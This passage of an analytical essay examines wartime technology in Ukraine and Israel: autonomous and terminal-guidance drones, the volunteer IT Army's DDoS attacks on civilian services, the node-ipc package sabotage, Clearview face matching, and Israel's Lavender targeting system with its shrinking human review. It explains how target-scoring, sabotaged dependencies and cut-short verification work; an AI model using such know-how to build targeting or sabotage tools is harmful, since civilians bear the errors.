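The developer would fix the problem of lost targets in the first week but might never hear about the civilians who were hit, partly because hitting civilians is the rarer error. An FPV drone also destroys its own camera when it explodes, and the people it hits are in territory where nobody from the company can ask questions.

This kind of feedback also misses data leaks, because an intruder who copies a map of troop positions has good reason to leave it working. Soldiers at the front are even less likely to notice misuse that begins after the war, for example if police use an army's video-recognition software at demonstrations. Catching these harms takes people whose job is to look for them, such as security testers, investigators of civilian deaths and lawyers. Ukraine has such people, but manufacturers do not have to wait for their checks under the faster approvals.

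When many small companies change their products quickly, it is also hard to get a fix to every user. Units can now buy drones directly, so two neighbouring units may fly different models with different software. A company that corrects a dangerous fault for one brigade still has to find everyone else who owns the drone. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* asks whether this pace of change can last without common standards.

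### Who chooses the target

In 2022 a person usually flew a small strike drone all the way to its target. Both armies then learned to jam the radio link, so pilots would lose the picture just before impact. Developers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone's computer steers the last stretch, even if the link fails.

The best-known maker of such systems is The Fourth Law. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, previously made Petcube, a camera that lets people watch their pets and throw them treats. In July 2025 the company launched TFL-1, a ready-made guidance module for FPV drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. After selecting an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, the pilot let go of the controls. The head of testing, call sign Stab,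 said "the drone is doing everything itself", but insisted that humans select the target.

The computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers in 20 seconds. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if a child runs into the road. The test showed that the drone could follow a moving car, something Euromaidan Press had earlier reported that Ukraine's AI drones did poorly. It did not show whether the car was military, which the pilot had to judge from a small video image.

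Developers disagreed about how close they were to removing the pilot. "Jack", an AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, said that "we're not at full independent 'killer robot' level". A colleague called "Walrus" said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. "Walrus" expected it to be in wider use within 18 months. In 2025 Azhnyuk predicted "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of the year. He later told WhoWhatWhy that his company was testing drones that took off, identified targets and pursued them on their own.

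Drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that such a drone had already killed people. He told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, people later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a truck and a couple of soldiers. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the government-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, notes that his statements are the only evidence. He also develops such weapons for a living, so reporting a successful test is good publicity for him.

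If the account is accurate, nobody checked before the strike whether the people in the drones' path were soldiers. The operators inspected the result only afterwards, too late to prevent a wrongful attack. The area was at the front, where civilians were less likely to be, but the laws of war also protect wounded and surrendering soldiers.

The defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants them changed, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He is also building a battery of 64 interceptor drones, for which autonomy is easier to justify because the targets would mostly be other drones. The terms used in the rules are unclear. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of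 an autonomous weapon and that its military uses the term for almost anything without a crew.

The meaning of "human control" has also shifted as the machines have improved. Azhnyuk told NPR in October 2026 that "in the end, it's the human that decides how to use that tool", but this would also be true of a fully autonomous drone, since somebody has to launch it. Stab made the narrower claim that a person chooses each target. Even this choice can become a formality if the software suggests the target. That same month, a user of one system praised it in Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda (2026), saying that you might not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and has already drawn a square around it.

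Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is too strong for cases where the operator has a clear picture and time to refuse. But a rule requiring a person to approve targets protects people only if operators sometimes refuse, and Ukraine has not published how often they do.

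### Refusing in an invaded country

Open refusal seems to be rare among Ukrainian programmers, although nobody appears to have counted cases. They wrote no equivalent of the Google letter. Journalists mostly interviewed people who had chosen to help, and someone with doubts had little reason to share them with a reporter while Russian missiles were hitting the city.

The draft makes refusal riskier. A company that the government recognizes as critically important can ask to exempt some of its employees from call-up, usually up to half of those liable to serve. A man who resigns loses his exemption and may soon be drafted. Martial law also prevents most men of military age from leaving the country. Stfalcon, the developer of the alert app, received critically important status in July 2023, but does not mention in its account whether it used the status to exempt anyone.

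Draft deferments put similar pressure on American defence engineers during the Vietnam War, but in Ukraine the rule also covers ordinary software companies. Managers also decide which employees to nominate for exemption, so an engineer who wants to delay a release may be reluctant to annoy them. Exemption may still help people who object only to fighting, because it lets them serve the country in a civilian job. It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer stays in his job because he believes in the product, because he fears being sent to the front, or both.

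Programmers who did not want to make weapons could quietly avoid it by working on something like the alert app, or by staying with foreign customers and donating. Hanna Zasukha, a marketing manager at a company that finds engineers for start-ups, told Pallardy, "The more we earn, the more we can donate." Several companies also kept paying full salaries to employees who had joined the army. In any statistics, people who moved to civilian projects for reasons of conscience cannot be distinguished from people who changed jobs for other reasons.

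There is also a serious moral case for taking part. Azhnyuk said he had to "do something to protect my country", and Roman Perimov, a consultant in the IT unit, put off a move to the United States to enlist. Russia had attacked their neighbours, and Ukraine was badly outnumbered. A programmer who could have helped a unit survive but chose not to would have left others to bear the danger. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project out of fear of Hitler made the same argument, but the Ukrainians had much better evidence of the threat because missiles were landing on their cities.

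This is a strong argument for joining the war effort, and it justifies accepting more risk from an untested alert app or a drone that may crash. It does not settle which weapons to build or how carefully to test them. The laws of war bind the defender as well as the invader, and the developers set out to protect Ukrainian civilians, including those in occupied towns. Protecting them is a good reason to skip a month of paperwork, but it is also a reason not to release software that cannot tell civilians from Russian soldiers, unless a person with a clear view and the power to stop the strike makes that distinction.

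## Civilian hackers, sabotaged code and departing developers, 2022–2026

Ukraine's government asked civilians to attack Russia from their own computers. In peacetime, security professionals test other people's systems only with the owner's permission, and most countries treat breaking into a system or blocking a website as a crime. Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, set that norm aside for Russian targets on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, when he invited volunteers from any country to join the "IT Army of Ukraine" through a Telegram channel.

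### The IT Army

The channel peaked at 307,186 subscribers in late March 2022, according to *Ukraine’s Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* (Soesanto, 2023). Most participants joined distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which use many computers to flood a website with traffic so that ordinary users cannot reach it. Moderators posted targets and told people to use any method they liked. They recommended no software at first, so volunteers downloaded random tools and clicked on malicious links in the group's own chat. The organizers later endorsed four tools and published instructions.

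In October 2022 the IT Army stopped announcing targets, because Russian companies were using the lists to prepare. The tools now fetched their targets from a central source, so volunteers could still leave but could no longer refuse a particular target. Some volunteers also rented cloud servers and gave the IT Army the login details. A weekly leaderboard ranked the 15 people who had generated the most traffic, although they might learn what they had attacked only from a later report, if at all. This is an extreme version of the divided work that Bandura described.

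The first targets included the websites of the Kremlin and the state news agency TASS. Organizers then timed attacks to cause the most inconvenience, targeting universities during enrolment, tax offices at the filing deadline, and cinemas and food delivery at weekends. DW's *Ukraine war* reports that in May 2022 the group claimed an attack that shut down Chestny Znak, a Russian system for checking that goods on sale are genuine. The digital ministry counted about 2,240 targets in the first year.

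A smaller in-house team, whose recruits had to pass tests of skill and loyalty, broke into systems. It attacked the video site RuTube and an electricity grid company, and the grid attack may have caused blackouts in the Leningrad region. Blocking a cinema website doesn't endanger people the way a blackout can.

It is unclear who chose the targets. A Dutch member told the newspaper De Volkskrant in 2022 that the 25 to 30 people in charge included employees of Ukraine's government and secret service. The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* later reported a Ukrainian cybersecurity official's denial that the state gave the group tasks. Soesanto finds it hard to believe that intelligence services would let thousands of hackers interfere with the services' operations, and I think he is right. Who chose the targets matters legally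 because a state is responsible for what hackers do on its instructions.

### What the volunteers risk

When The Record interviewed the IT Army's spokesman, "Ted", in 2024, the group had no legal standing in Ukraine and its attacks were punishable under Ukrainian law. Ted, a technology entrepreneur with little previous interest in hacking, wanted the state to recognize members as combatants. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a 2022 report by Soesanto, points out that Estonia had organized its volunteers in advance, in a purely defensive unit, while Ukraine improvised.

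Ukraine has since worked on a replacement, a military cyber force with a reserve for civilian specialists. The government's bill reached parliament in December 2024 and passed its first reading in October 2025. In November, Viktor Taran, a Ukrainian serviceman, complained in the magazine Focus that people who had been fighting online since 2022 still lacked a proper legal basis. The bill was still awaiting its second reading in June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026), which also describes planned rewards of over a million hryvnias for successful operations. Under the bill, reservists would train under military command but keep their civilian status, according to IT Ukraine Association's *First step towards creating cyber forces*. That may not give them the protection Ted wanted.

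Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Peperkamp's *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare* sets out the Red Cross's three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, for example to military operations, must cause that harm directly, and must support one side against the other. Disrupting an army's network during an assault could meet all three tests, but flooding a cinema's website with traffic probably fails the first.

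Pascucci and Sanger (2022), two American military lawyers, argued in *Cyber Norms in the Context of Armed Conflict* that most volunteers' activities at the time were unlikely to qualify. They added that an invaded country need not follow the voluntary peacetime norms for cyberspace that states agreed to at the United Nations. But that does not protect individual hackers. A volunteer in the United States has little reason to fear a Russian missile but could face prosecution at home for breaking into a computer. A volunteer captured by Russia would not have a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war.

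### Eight rules and two promises

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published eight rules for civilian hackers on 4 October 2023. In shortened form, the list from the ICRC (2023) is:

1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects.
2. Do not use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects alike.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
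4. Never target medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things people need to survive, such as drinking water, or things that can release dangerous forces, such as dams.
6. Do not threaten violence to terrorize civilians.
7. Do not encourage or help others to break the laws of war.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

In *Civilian hackers in war*, Rodenhäuser (2026), a legal adviser at the organization, explains that the eight rules restate existing law in simpler words. He cites the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War, in which an American tribunal held that the laws of war bind private individuals as well as officials. For most of the rules, a violation may be a war crime.

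The first rule, however, covers only "attacks", which the ICRC defines as operations that can be expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to injure or kill people. A bank's website that works again the next morning may not count as disabled. Rodenhäuser replies that hackers are still restricted, because a separate treaty rule requires the warring parties to direct all their operations only at military objectives.

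Hackers on both sides at first treated the rules with contempt. The Record's *‘War has no rules’* describes how the pro-Ukrainian group Hdr0 replaced the home page of the Russian Red Cross with its own message. Sean Townsend of the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance called hacking "one of the most humane ways" to hit an enemy's infrastructure, compared with bombing. Pascucci and Sanger had similarly argued that limits on hacking can lead to deaths if the alternative is violence. This is a good argument when an intrusion replaces an air strike, but it does not justify shutting down a food delivery service that would not otherwise have been bombed.

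Within days the two largest groups promised to comply with the rules, according to the BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict*. The leader of Killnet accepted them, although the pro-Russian group had just dismissed them as unworkable. The IT Army promised its "best efforts" to follow them, even if that put it at a disadvantage, and said it had never allowed attacks on healthcare. The BBC expected a large fall in attacks.

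The IT Army kept attacking civilian services. Late that October, about three weeks after the promise, it claimed an attack on internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine. CEPA's *Ukraine volunteer IT army confronts tech legal challenges* reports that the largest providers there went offline, so many of the people cut off were presumably Ukrainian. In March 2024 the group claimed attacks on Russian internet providers and a ticket payment system. An internet provider can be a military target if an army depends on it, but the IT Army boasted that cable internet was "important infrastructure for the economy".

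These cases show that the group attacked civilian targets, but not whether it did so less often than before. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva non-profit, had attributed at least 92 attacks to the IT Army over two years, while the group claimed to have affected more than 400 companies in the last year alone. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* notes that documented attacks had declined since 2022, as other hackers formed their own groups. A lower count after October 2023 would therefore be weak evidence that the rules had worked. The available sources give no comparable count for Killnet.

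The Ukrainian government did not distance itself from the IT Army after the promise either. The ICRC had just reminded states that they must not encourage civilians to break the laws of war. On 11 October 2023, a week after the rules appeared, the IT Army thanked the digital ministry for recognizing its recent successes.

### Code that attacked its users

In March 2022 an American programmer used his own software to attack people in Russia and Belarus. He maintained node-ipc, a free package that lets programs exchange messages. Developers usually build programs partly from packages that volunteers share through sites such as npm, and many of their systems install new versions automatically. This practice depends on trusting maintainers not to deliberately harm the people who use their code.

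*In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) describes the node-ipc case. On computers with internet addresses in Russia or Belarus, two new versions of the package overwrote every file they could with a heart symbol. The maintainer soon released a version without the destructive code, and the two harmful versions were removed from npm. GitHub, the code-sharing site that owns npm, classed the change as a critical vulnerability.

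Developers downloaded node-ipc about a million times a week, partly because tools for the popular Vue.js framework used it. Far fewer people were exposed to the destructive code, since it was available only briefly and the Vue tools relied on an older series of the package. The code selected its targets only by the location of their internet address, which cannot distinguish a Russian army office from a hospital or an opponent of the war. A person claiming to work for an American human-rights group wrote on GitHub that the code had wiped evidence of war crimes from a server in Belarus, but this remains unconfirmed.

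The maintainer then published a second package, peacenotwar, and added it to node-ipc. It put a message of peace on users' desktops. He said everything was public and documented, and that people who disliked it could stay on an older version they had checked. But few teams read every line of every package they use, and the sabotage made installing updates look dangerous, even though teams need them for security fixes.

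Many developers were angry. One wrote on GitHub that trust based on developers' goodwill was "practically gone". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defended protest as free speech but said the harm from vandalizing shared projects far outweighed any benefit. Kula quotes these reactions without counting them, so they may overrepresent people who were upset enough to post.

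Other protests did no damage. The maintainer of es5-ext, another widely used package, showed an anti-war message to people whose computers were set to Russian time zones. Fan, Wang and colleagues later analysed more than two thousand posts about es5-ext and Colors.js, a package whose maintainer had sabotaged it over unpaid work. People argued about repairs, the maintainers' reputations and their right to protest. Showing a message is clearly different from deleting files, but both use access that people granted for another purpose.

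Companies also disrupted shared projects. When GitHub suspended some Russian accounts after the invasion, those developers' contributions disappeared too. The maintainer of two popular tools for Apple developers noticed only while writing release notes, when pull requests (proposed changes) he had reviewed disappeared. GitHub later restored them.

### Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI had collected more than ten billion photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Its software compares a face with these photographs and returns likely matches, with links to where they appeared. Italy's data protection authority announced a €20 million fine against the company on 9 March 2022. Three days later, according to Reuters, Ukraine's defence ministry began using the software free of charge. More than two billion of the photographs came from VKontakte, a Russian social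 network, which made the collection particularly useful for identifying Russian soldiers.

Clearview offered the software for identifying the dead, reuniting refugees with their families and screening people at checkpoints. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. The IT Army said it had used the results to inform the families of 582 soldiers of their deaths, sometimes by sending photographs of the bodies. Fedorov called such messages a courtesy to the soldiers' mothers, while critics called them psychological warfare. A wrong match could also send a family a photograph of a stranger's body when their son was still alive.

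Time magazine reported that by November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had the software. They also used it to find collaborators, build war-crimes cases and trace children whom Russia had taken. Tracing children is an excellent use, and a mistake need not do much harm because other evidence can confirm the match. A mistake is more dangerous for a suspected collaborator, especially if investigators treat the match as proof.

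Privacy International, a British campaign group, urged Clearview to stop its work in Ukraine because the software might mistake civilians for soldiers. This danger is serious at checkpoints, where Israel later also used facial recognition in Gaza. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 10,000 travellers are enemy agents, and that the software flags 90% of agents and 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag an average of 4.5 agents and about 50 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in twelve would be an agent. Clearview said police should never rely on its matches alone, but a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may have little time to look for other evidence.

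Ukraine had a much better reason to use Clearview's software than a police force investigating shoplifting. But the emergency does not explain why so many agencies needed access, and the people whose photographs Clearview had collected could not challenge searches they did not know about. Ukraine's use of the software was also powerful advertising for Clearview, whose product European regulators considered illegal.

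### Developers who left Russia

Programmers in Russia could also refuse to take part in the war by leaving the country. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) measured how many left, using the locations developers give on their GitHub profiles, which mapping software converted into countries. He started with a February 2021 census of developers who had made at least 100 code contributions in the previous two years. In June and November 2022 he rechecked about 45,000 profiles from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region, including Poland, Estonia and Serbia.

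| Location in February 2021 | Developers | New country by June 2022 | New country by November 2022 | No usable location by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

At the comparison countries' rate, about 435 of the Russian developers would have moved. About 1,725 did, some 1,300 more. The true number could be higher, because some of those who removed their location had probably left. It could also be lower, because GitHub does not verify locations and a freelancer in Moscow had good reason to claim to live elsewhere, and because some people may have moved in the year before the invasion.

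The study did not collect people's reasons for moving. Sanctions made it harder to work for foreign clients, and young men had reason to fear conscription. Between June and November, the share of Russians listing a new country rose by 3.7 percentage points, against 0.5 in the comparison countries. Russia announced a partial call-up in September, so fear of having to serve probably explains part of the rise. Men who left for that reason may have thought the war was wrong or just not wanted to die in it. In Belarus, repression after the 2020 election had already given people another reason to leave.

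Opportunity also mattered. Among those who left Russia, 43% had previously worked on projects with developers abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. Such contacts make it easier to find a job and a place to live, whatever a person thinks of the war. Someone who opposed the war but had to care for a parent in Moscow would count as having stayed. The people who left had also been more active, averaging 418 contributions in 2019 and 2020 compared with 301 for those who stayed, so Russian projects lost some of their busiest members.

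Leaving Russia did not always mean refusing to work for it. Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, said in December 2022 that about 80% of the IT specialists who had left still worked for Russian companies. He had an interest in playing down the loss, but even a much lower figure would mean that many emigrants still worked for Russian employers.

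## Israel's wartime AI tools and how they were checked, 2023–2026

In Israel, technology workers began building software within a day of the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages into Gaza. Some volunteered as civilians to search for the missing. The army called up others as reservists, who worked partly on software for finding people to attack.

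### The civilian war rooms

Karine Nahon, a data scientist at Reichman University, had spent nine months helping to lead protests against the government's plans for the courts. On the morning of the October 7 attack, the protest leaders met on Zoom and decided to set up a civilian war room. Nahon offered to look for missing people and expected to be home after five or six hours, she recalled in ISRAEL21c's *How volunteers used AI to identify the missing from October 7*. She asked for help in WhatsApp groups with 25,000 members and had 1,500 volunteers the next day. The Forward's *‘I found a hostage!’* describes three auditorium-sized rooms at Tel Aviv's convention centre, where start-up founders worked with systems they had developed to coordinate the protests.

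Neither the army nor the interior ministry could say how many people had been in the area. In two days the volunteers gathered 200,000 videos from witnesses and by scraping TikTok, Telegram and WhatsApp. Ordinary face recognition often failed because blood or injuries hid the faces. Volunteers went through the footage frame by frame, looking for tattoos, jewellery and pyjama patterns, and wrote new software to compare voices and bodies. By Nahon's account, they cut a list of up to 10,000 possibly missing people to about 4,300 in three days. After three and a half weeks they had established what had happened to all but 50.

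Nahon believed that after a week there would be almost no chance of finding anyone alive. The volunteers had no time to test their software as a laboratory would, but she said there was "zero margin for error" because the whole country was waiting to hear who had survived. Volunteers could report a sighting only if they were completely sure of it. They all had to work on site, and the organizers turned away anyone with a close relative among the abducted.

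Refael Franco, a former deputy head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, turned his company into a second war room. Global News' *Inside the ‘civilian war room’ where Israeli volunteers hunt for the prisoners* (2023) reports that 40 volunteers there compared photographs from families with 300,000 images from social media and found about 50 matches. Franco told AFP, "Our main purpose is to save lives" (Taipei Times, 2023).

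A search of this size needs people to check the results. Comparing 200 missing people with 300,000 images takes 60 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matched only one pair in a million, it would still produce 60 false matches, more than all the matches the team reported. The Organization for World Peace describes the volunteers' use of Amazon's Rekognition, which Amazon had stopped selling to police departments after critics showed that it made false matches. The volunteers' use is easier to defend because a mother can usually tell whether a photograph shows her son.

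The volunteers copied images of wounded, captive and dead people who could not consent. They had to work quickly because the platforms kept removing Hamas's videos. In their accounts, the organizers do not name any privacy law they set aside or exemption they obtained. The rules that Israel is known to have relaxed applied to the state. Tel Aviv University's *Interview in Calcalist about the Emergency Privacy Bill* describes an emergency amendment that would open the national database of faces and fingerprints to help identify victims. *Israel’s War Against Hamas Prompts Emergency Data Protection Measures* (Ravia and Hammer, 2023) explains that the army could also, for three months, enter the computers behind fixed cameras and delete footage, but only in urgent cases when there was no time to get the owner's consent.

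Identifying the dead was a good reason to open the biometric database, but Shomrim's *The Nightmare After the Nightmare* argued that the government also used the war to expand its access to citizens' data unrelated to security. In February 2024, Israel's privacy regulator found that civilian organizations helping the public during the war had generally left applicants' personal details unsecured, according to IAPP's *Israel's PPA publishes report on security vulnerabilities of organizations assisting public* (2024).

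### From hostages to checkpoints

The Israeli military ran its own facial recognition programme in Gaza. IAPP summarizes a New York Times report in which Israeli officers and soldiers said the programme began as a way to identify hostages. The military then used it to look for people with ties to Hamas, and to collect and catalogue the faces of Palestinians. This is a clear case of function creep, because the search for hostages could not justify a general catalogue of Palestinians' faces.

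The civilian and military programmes had some people in common. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that elite units, including the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, were calling up some of the volunteers in Franco's war room. Both war rooms gave their findings to the security forces. But journalists who described the checkpoint system did not report that it used the volunteers' software or images, so there is no evidence that one was developed from the other.

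*Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by Leiden University researcher Emelie Andersin and published by the Lieber Institute, collects what is known about the checkpoints. In November 2023 the United Nations reported that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show identity cards and submit to what appeared to be a face scan. The research group Forensic Architecture later identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras. Unit 8200 ran the facial recognition programme with tools that included Google Photos, which could pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage.

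Whistleblowers said the system had flagged civilians as wanted militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. One of those arrested was the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who told the New York Times that soldiers held and beat him for two days before telling him his interrogation had been a mistake. The reports do not give the number of wrongful arrests.

As with Clearview's software in Ukraine, a false match is more dangerous at a checkpoint than in a search for missing people. Volunteers and relatives can discard wrong matches, so software set to suggest every possible match works well for them, but the same setting would lead to many wrongful arrests at a checkpoint.

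Andersin argues that compulsory face scans may break the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing civilians to obtain information. Her argument depends on whether a face counts as information, and she notes that other scholars see no direct ban on facial recognition in the laws of war. It is harder to dispute her point that a correct match shows who someone is, but not whether that person is a fighter, a civilian or a wounded soldier who may not be attacked.

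### The Studio

In April 2025 the New York Times reported that reservists had joined Unit 8200's work on AI. The unit set up a centre called The Studio to match experts with AI projects. Enlisted soldiers worked there with reservists whose civilian employers included Google, Microsoft and Meta. Four Israeli officials told the newspaper that, after the Hamas attack, the military had quickly cleared AI technologies for use. They did not say which tests it had shortened or dropped.

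Google said that its employees' work as reservists was not connected to the company. At the time its AI principles still ruled out designing AI for weapons, but they did not bind an engineer whom the army had called up. The army could therefore draw on the skills of Google's staff without signing a contract that their colleagues might protest against, as they had over Project Maven. (Microsoft's later inquiry concerned the unit's use of its cloud services.)

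One of the unit's projects was a tool for locating callers from the sound of their calls. Engineers had developed it about ten years earlier, but the army had never used it in battle. After the attack, Unit 8200 added AI and tried the tool on the calls of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. It gave an approximate location, and the air force bombed the area on 31 October 2023. The strike killed Biari. The monitoring group Airwars estimates that it also killed at least 125 other people.

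The engineers had at most 24 days to improve and test the tool. It located Biari only roughly, and doubling the error in a location quadruples the area to be searched or bombed. The software did not decide how many deaths were acceptable. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), cites three officers who named Biari among the leaders whom commanders chose to attack despite knowing that each strike would endanger more than 100 civilians. A better location might have allowed a smaller strike, although the military says it needs heavy bombs to reach Hamas's tunnels. In 2025 the military said it was still investigating the attack.

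Unit 8200 also built a large language model for Arabic. According to the Times report on The Studio, it trained the model on decades of intercepted messages and calls, which gave it far more everyday speech in dialect than commercial developers had. Officers questioned the model through a chatbot, for example to gauge reactions in Lebanon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader in September 2024. The model sometimes misread new slang and English words written in Arabic letters, and it returned pictures of pipes when officers asked for guns. Officers who knew the dialects corrected its answers.

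A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 found that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists as it recruited engineers, and that engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit by the time of the October 7, 2023 attack. An internal audit had already found that one language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer. Reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so commanders could not tell which findings needed further checking.

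### Lavender

Lavender is a decision-support system that recommends people as possible targets but leaves the formal decision to an officer. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) described it from interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

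Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how such scoring probably works, based on a February 2023 talk by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a closely related tool. Engineers give the program data on people whom the military already suspects of being militants. It looks for traits they share, then searches the rest of the population for people with similar traits. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests these traits could include sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

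The method has no reliable list of civilians to learn from. The people not already identified as militants include an unknown number who are, so engineers cannot easily tell whether a newly flagged person is a militant or a civilian. Somebody has to investigate a sample of the names to check.

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war the army let officers adopt an AI tool's list of names without looking at the data behind it. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer, "B.", said he spent about "20 seconds" on each name, checking only that the person was a man. Women do not serve in the armed wings, so a woman's name or voice would reveal an error. This check could not catch what B. called the most common mistake, which happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or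 another man.

Review had been much slower before the war. The Washington Post found that analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. When the war began, the army reduced the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One person said "they cut the work in half," which the person considered acceptable in war, but that people then sometimes cut all of it. The Post also reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours.

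Kingsley found similar variation between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas, while three officers said that in their units a listing in Lavender was enough. Some people may have spoken to more than one newspaper, so these accounts may not be fully independent. Together, they still make it likely that some units did almost no checking in the first weeks, but they do not show that the whole army worked this way.

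### What the Lavender figures imply

B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of them were marked by mistake, that is about 3,700 people. With a sample of 400, sampling error alone means the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

It is also unclear whom the sample check counted as correctly identified. Its standard was affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted these workers as correct matches, the list included more civilians than the error rate suggests.

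The size of the list depended on the threshold score officers chose. On days without enough targets they lowered it, B. said, because superiors were shouting for more. The people this added probably included a higher share of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 20,000 people with the highest scores included 5% errors and the full list of 37,000 included 10%. The first group would contain 1,000 errors and the full list 3,700, so the 17,000 people added by lowering the threshold would include 2,700 errors, or about 16%. Checking accuracy at one threshold therefore gives little information about accuracy at another.

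Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 people on the list the air force attacked. The number cannot be a count of deaths, since Gaza's health ministry recorded about 15,000 war deaths in total in the first six weeks. The officers also disagreed about the timing of the mass bombing of junior militants. One said it lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved the use of the whole list at about the time the bombing would have ended by that account.

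The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the centre that produced targets. The table compares the time spent on each name with the available staff, assuming that 100 of these soldiers were on duty at any time and did nothing but check Lavender's list.

| Time per name | Total work for 37,000 names | Time for 100 people working around the clock |
|---|---|---|
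| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 19 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

A shortage of staff can explain why the army gave up five-hour investigations, since investigating everyone that way would have delayed some attacks by more than two months. It does not explain checks of 20 seconds, because spending half an hour on each name would have taken about a week. Many of these men were low-ranking, and one officer called them "garbage targets". Delaying an attack on a junior fighter by a week mattered little compared with bombing the wrong family, though the army may have wanted to kill these men before they could fight its ground troops.

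### How many civilians a strike could endanger

The army also loosened its limits on how many civilian deaths an officer could risk, then later partly tightened them, Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times found. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
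| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 in each strike |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 a day |
| 10 October 2023 | The army removes the daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | Special permission to endanger more than 10 when attacking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes above that level, except against the most senior commanders |

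Officers gave +972 Magazine slightly different figures, saying that the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilian deaths, and that it fell to five after a week before rising again. These figures were maximums rather than forecasts of the actual toll. Fifteen deaths for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would come to 555,000, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. But strikes that killed many people became more common. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere.

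A limit on civilian casualties protects civilians only if officers can estimate how many people are in a building. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then usually assumed that the same share remained in the target building. According to The Washington Post, a program showed a green light if no more than 25% of the residents seemed to remain, and a commander could then decide whether to attack.

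The Malaka family's house in Gaza City shows how far wrong this estimate could be. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, so four would have remained if a quarter had stayed. But relatives had moved in from elsewhere, and 52 people were inside when the air force bombed the house on 16 November 2023, according to two brothers who survived. At least 42 died. The military said it was attacking a tunnel.

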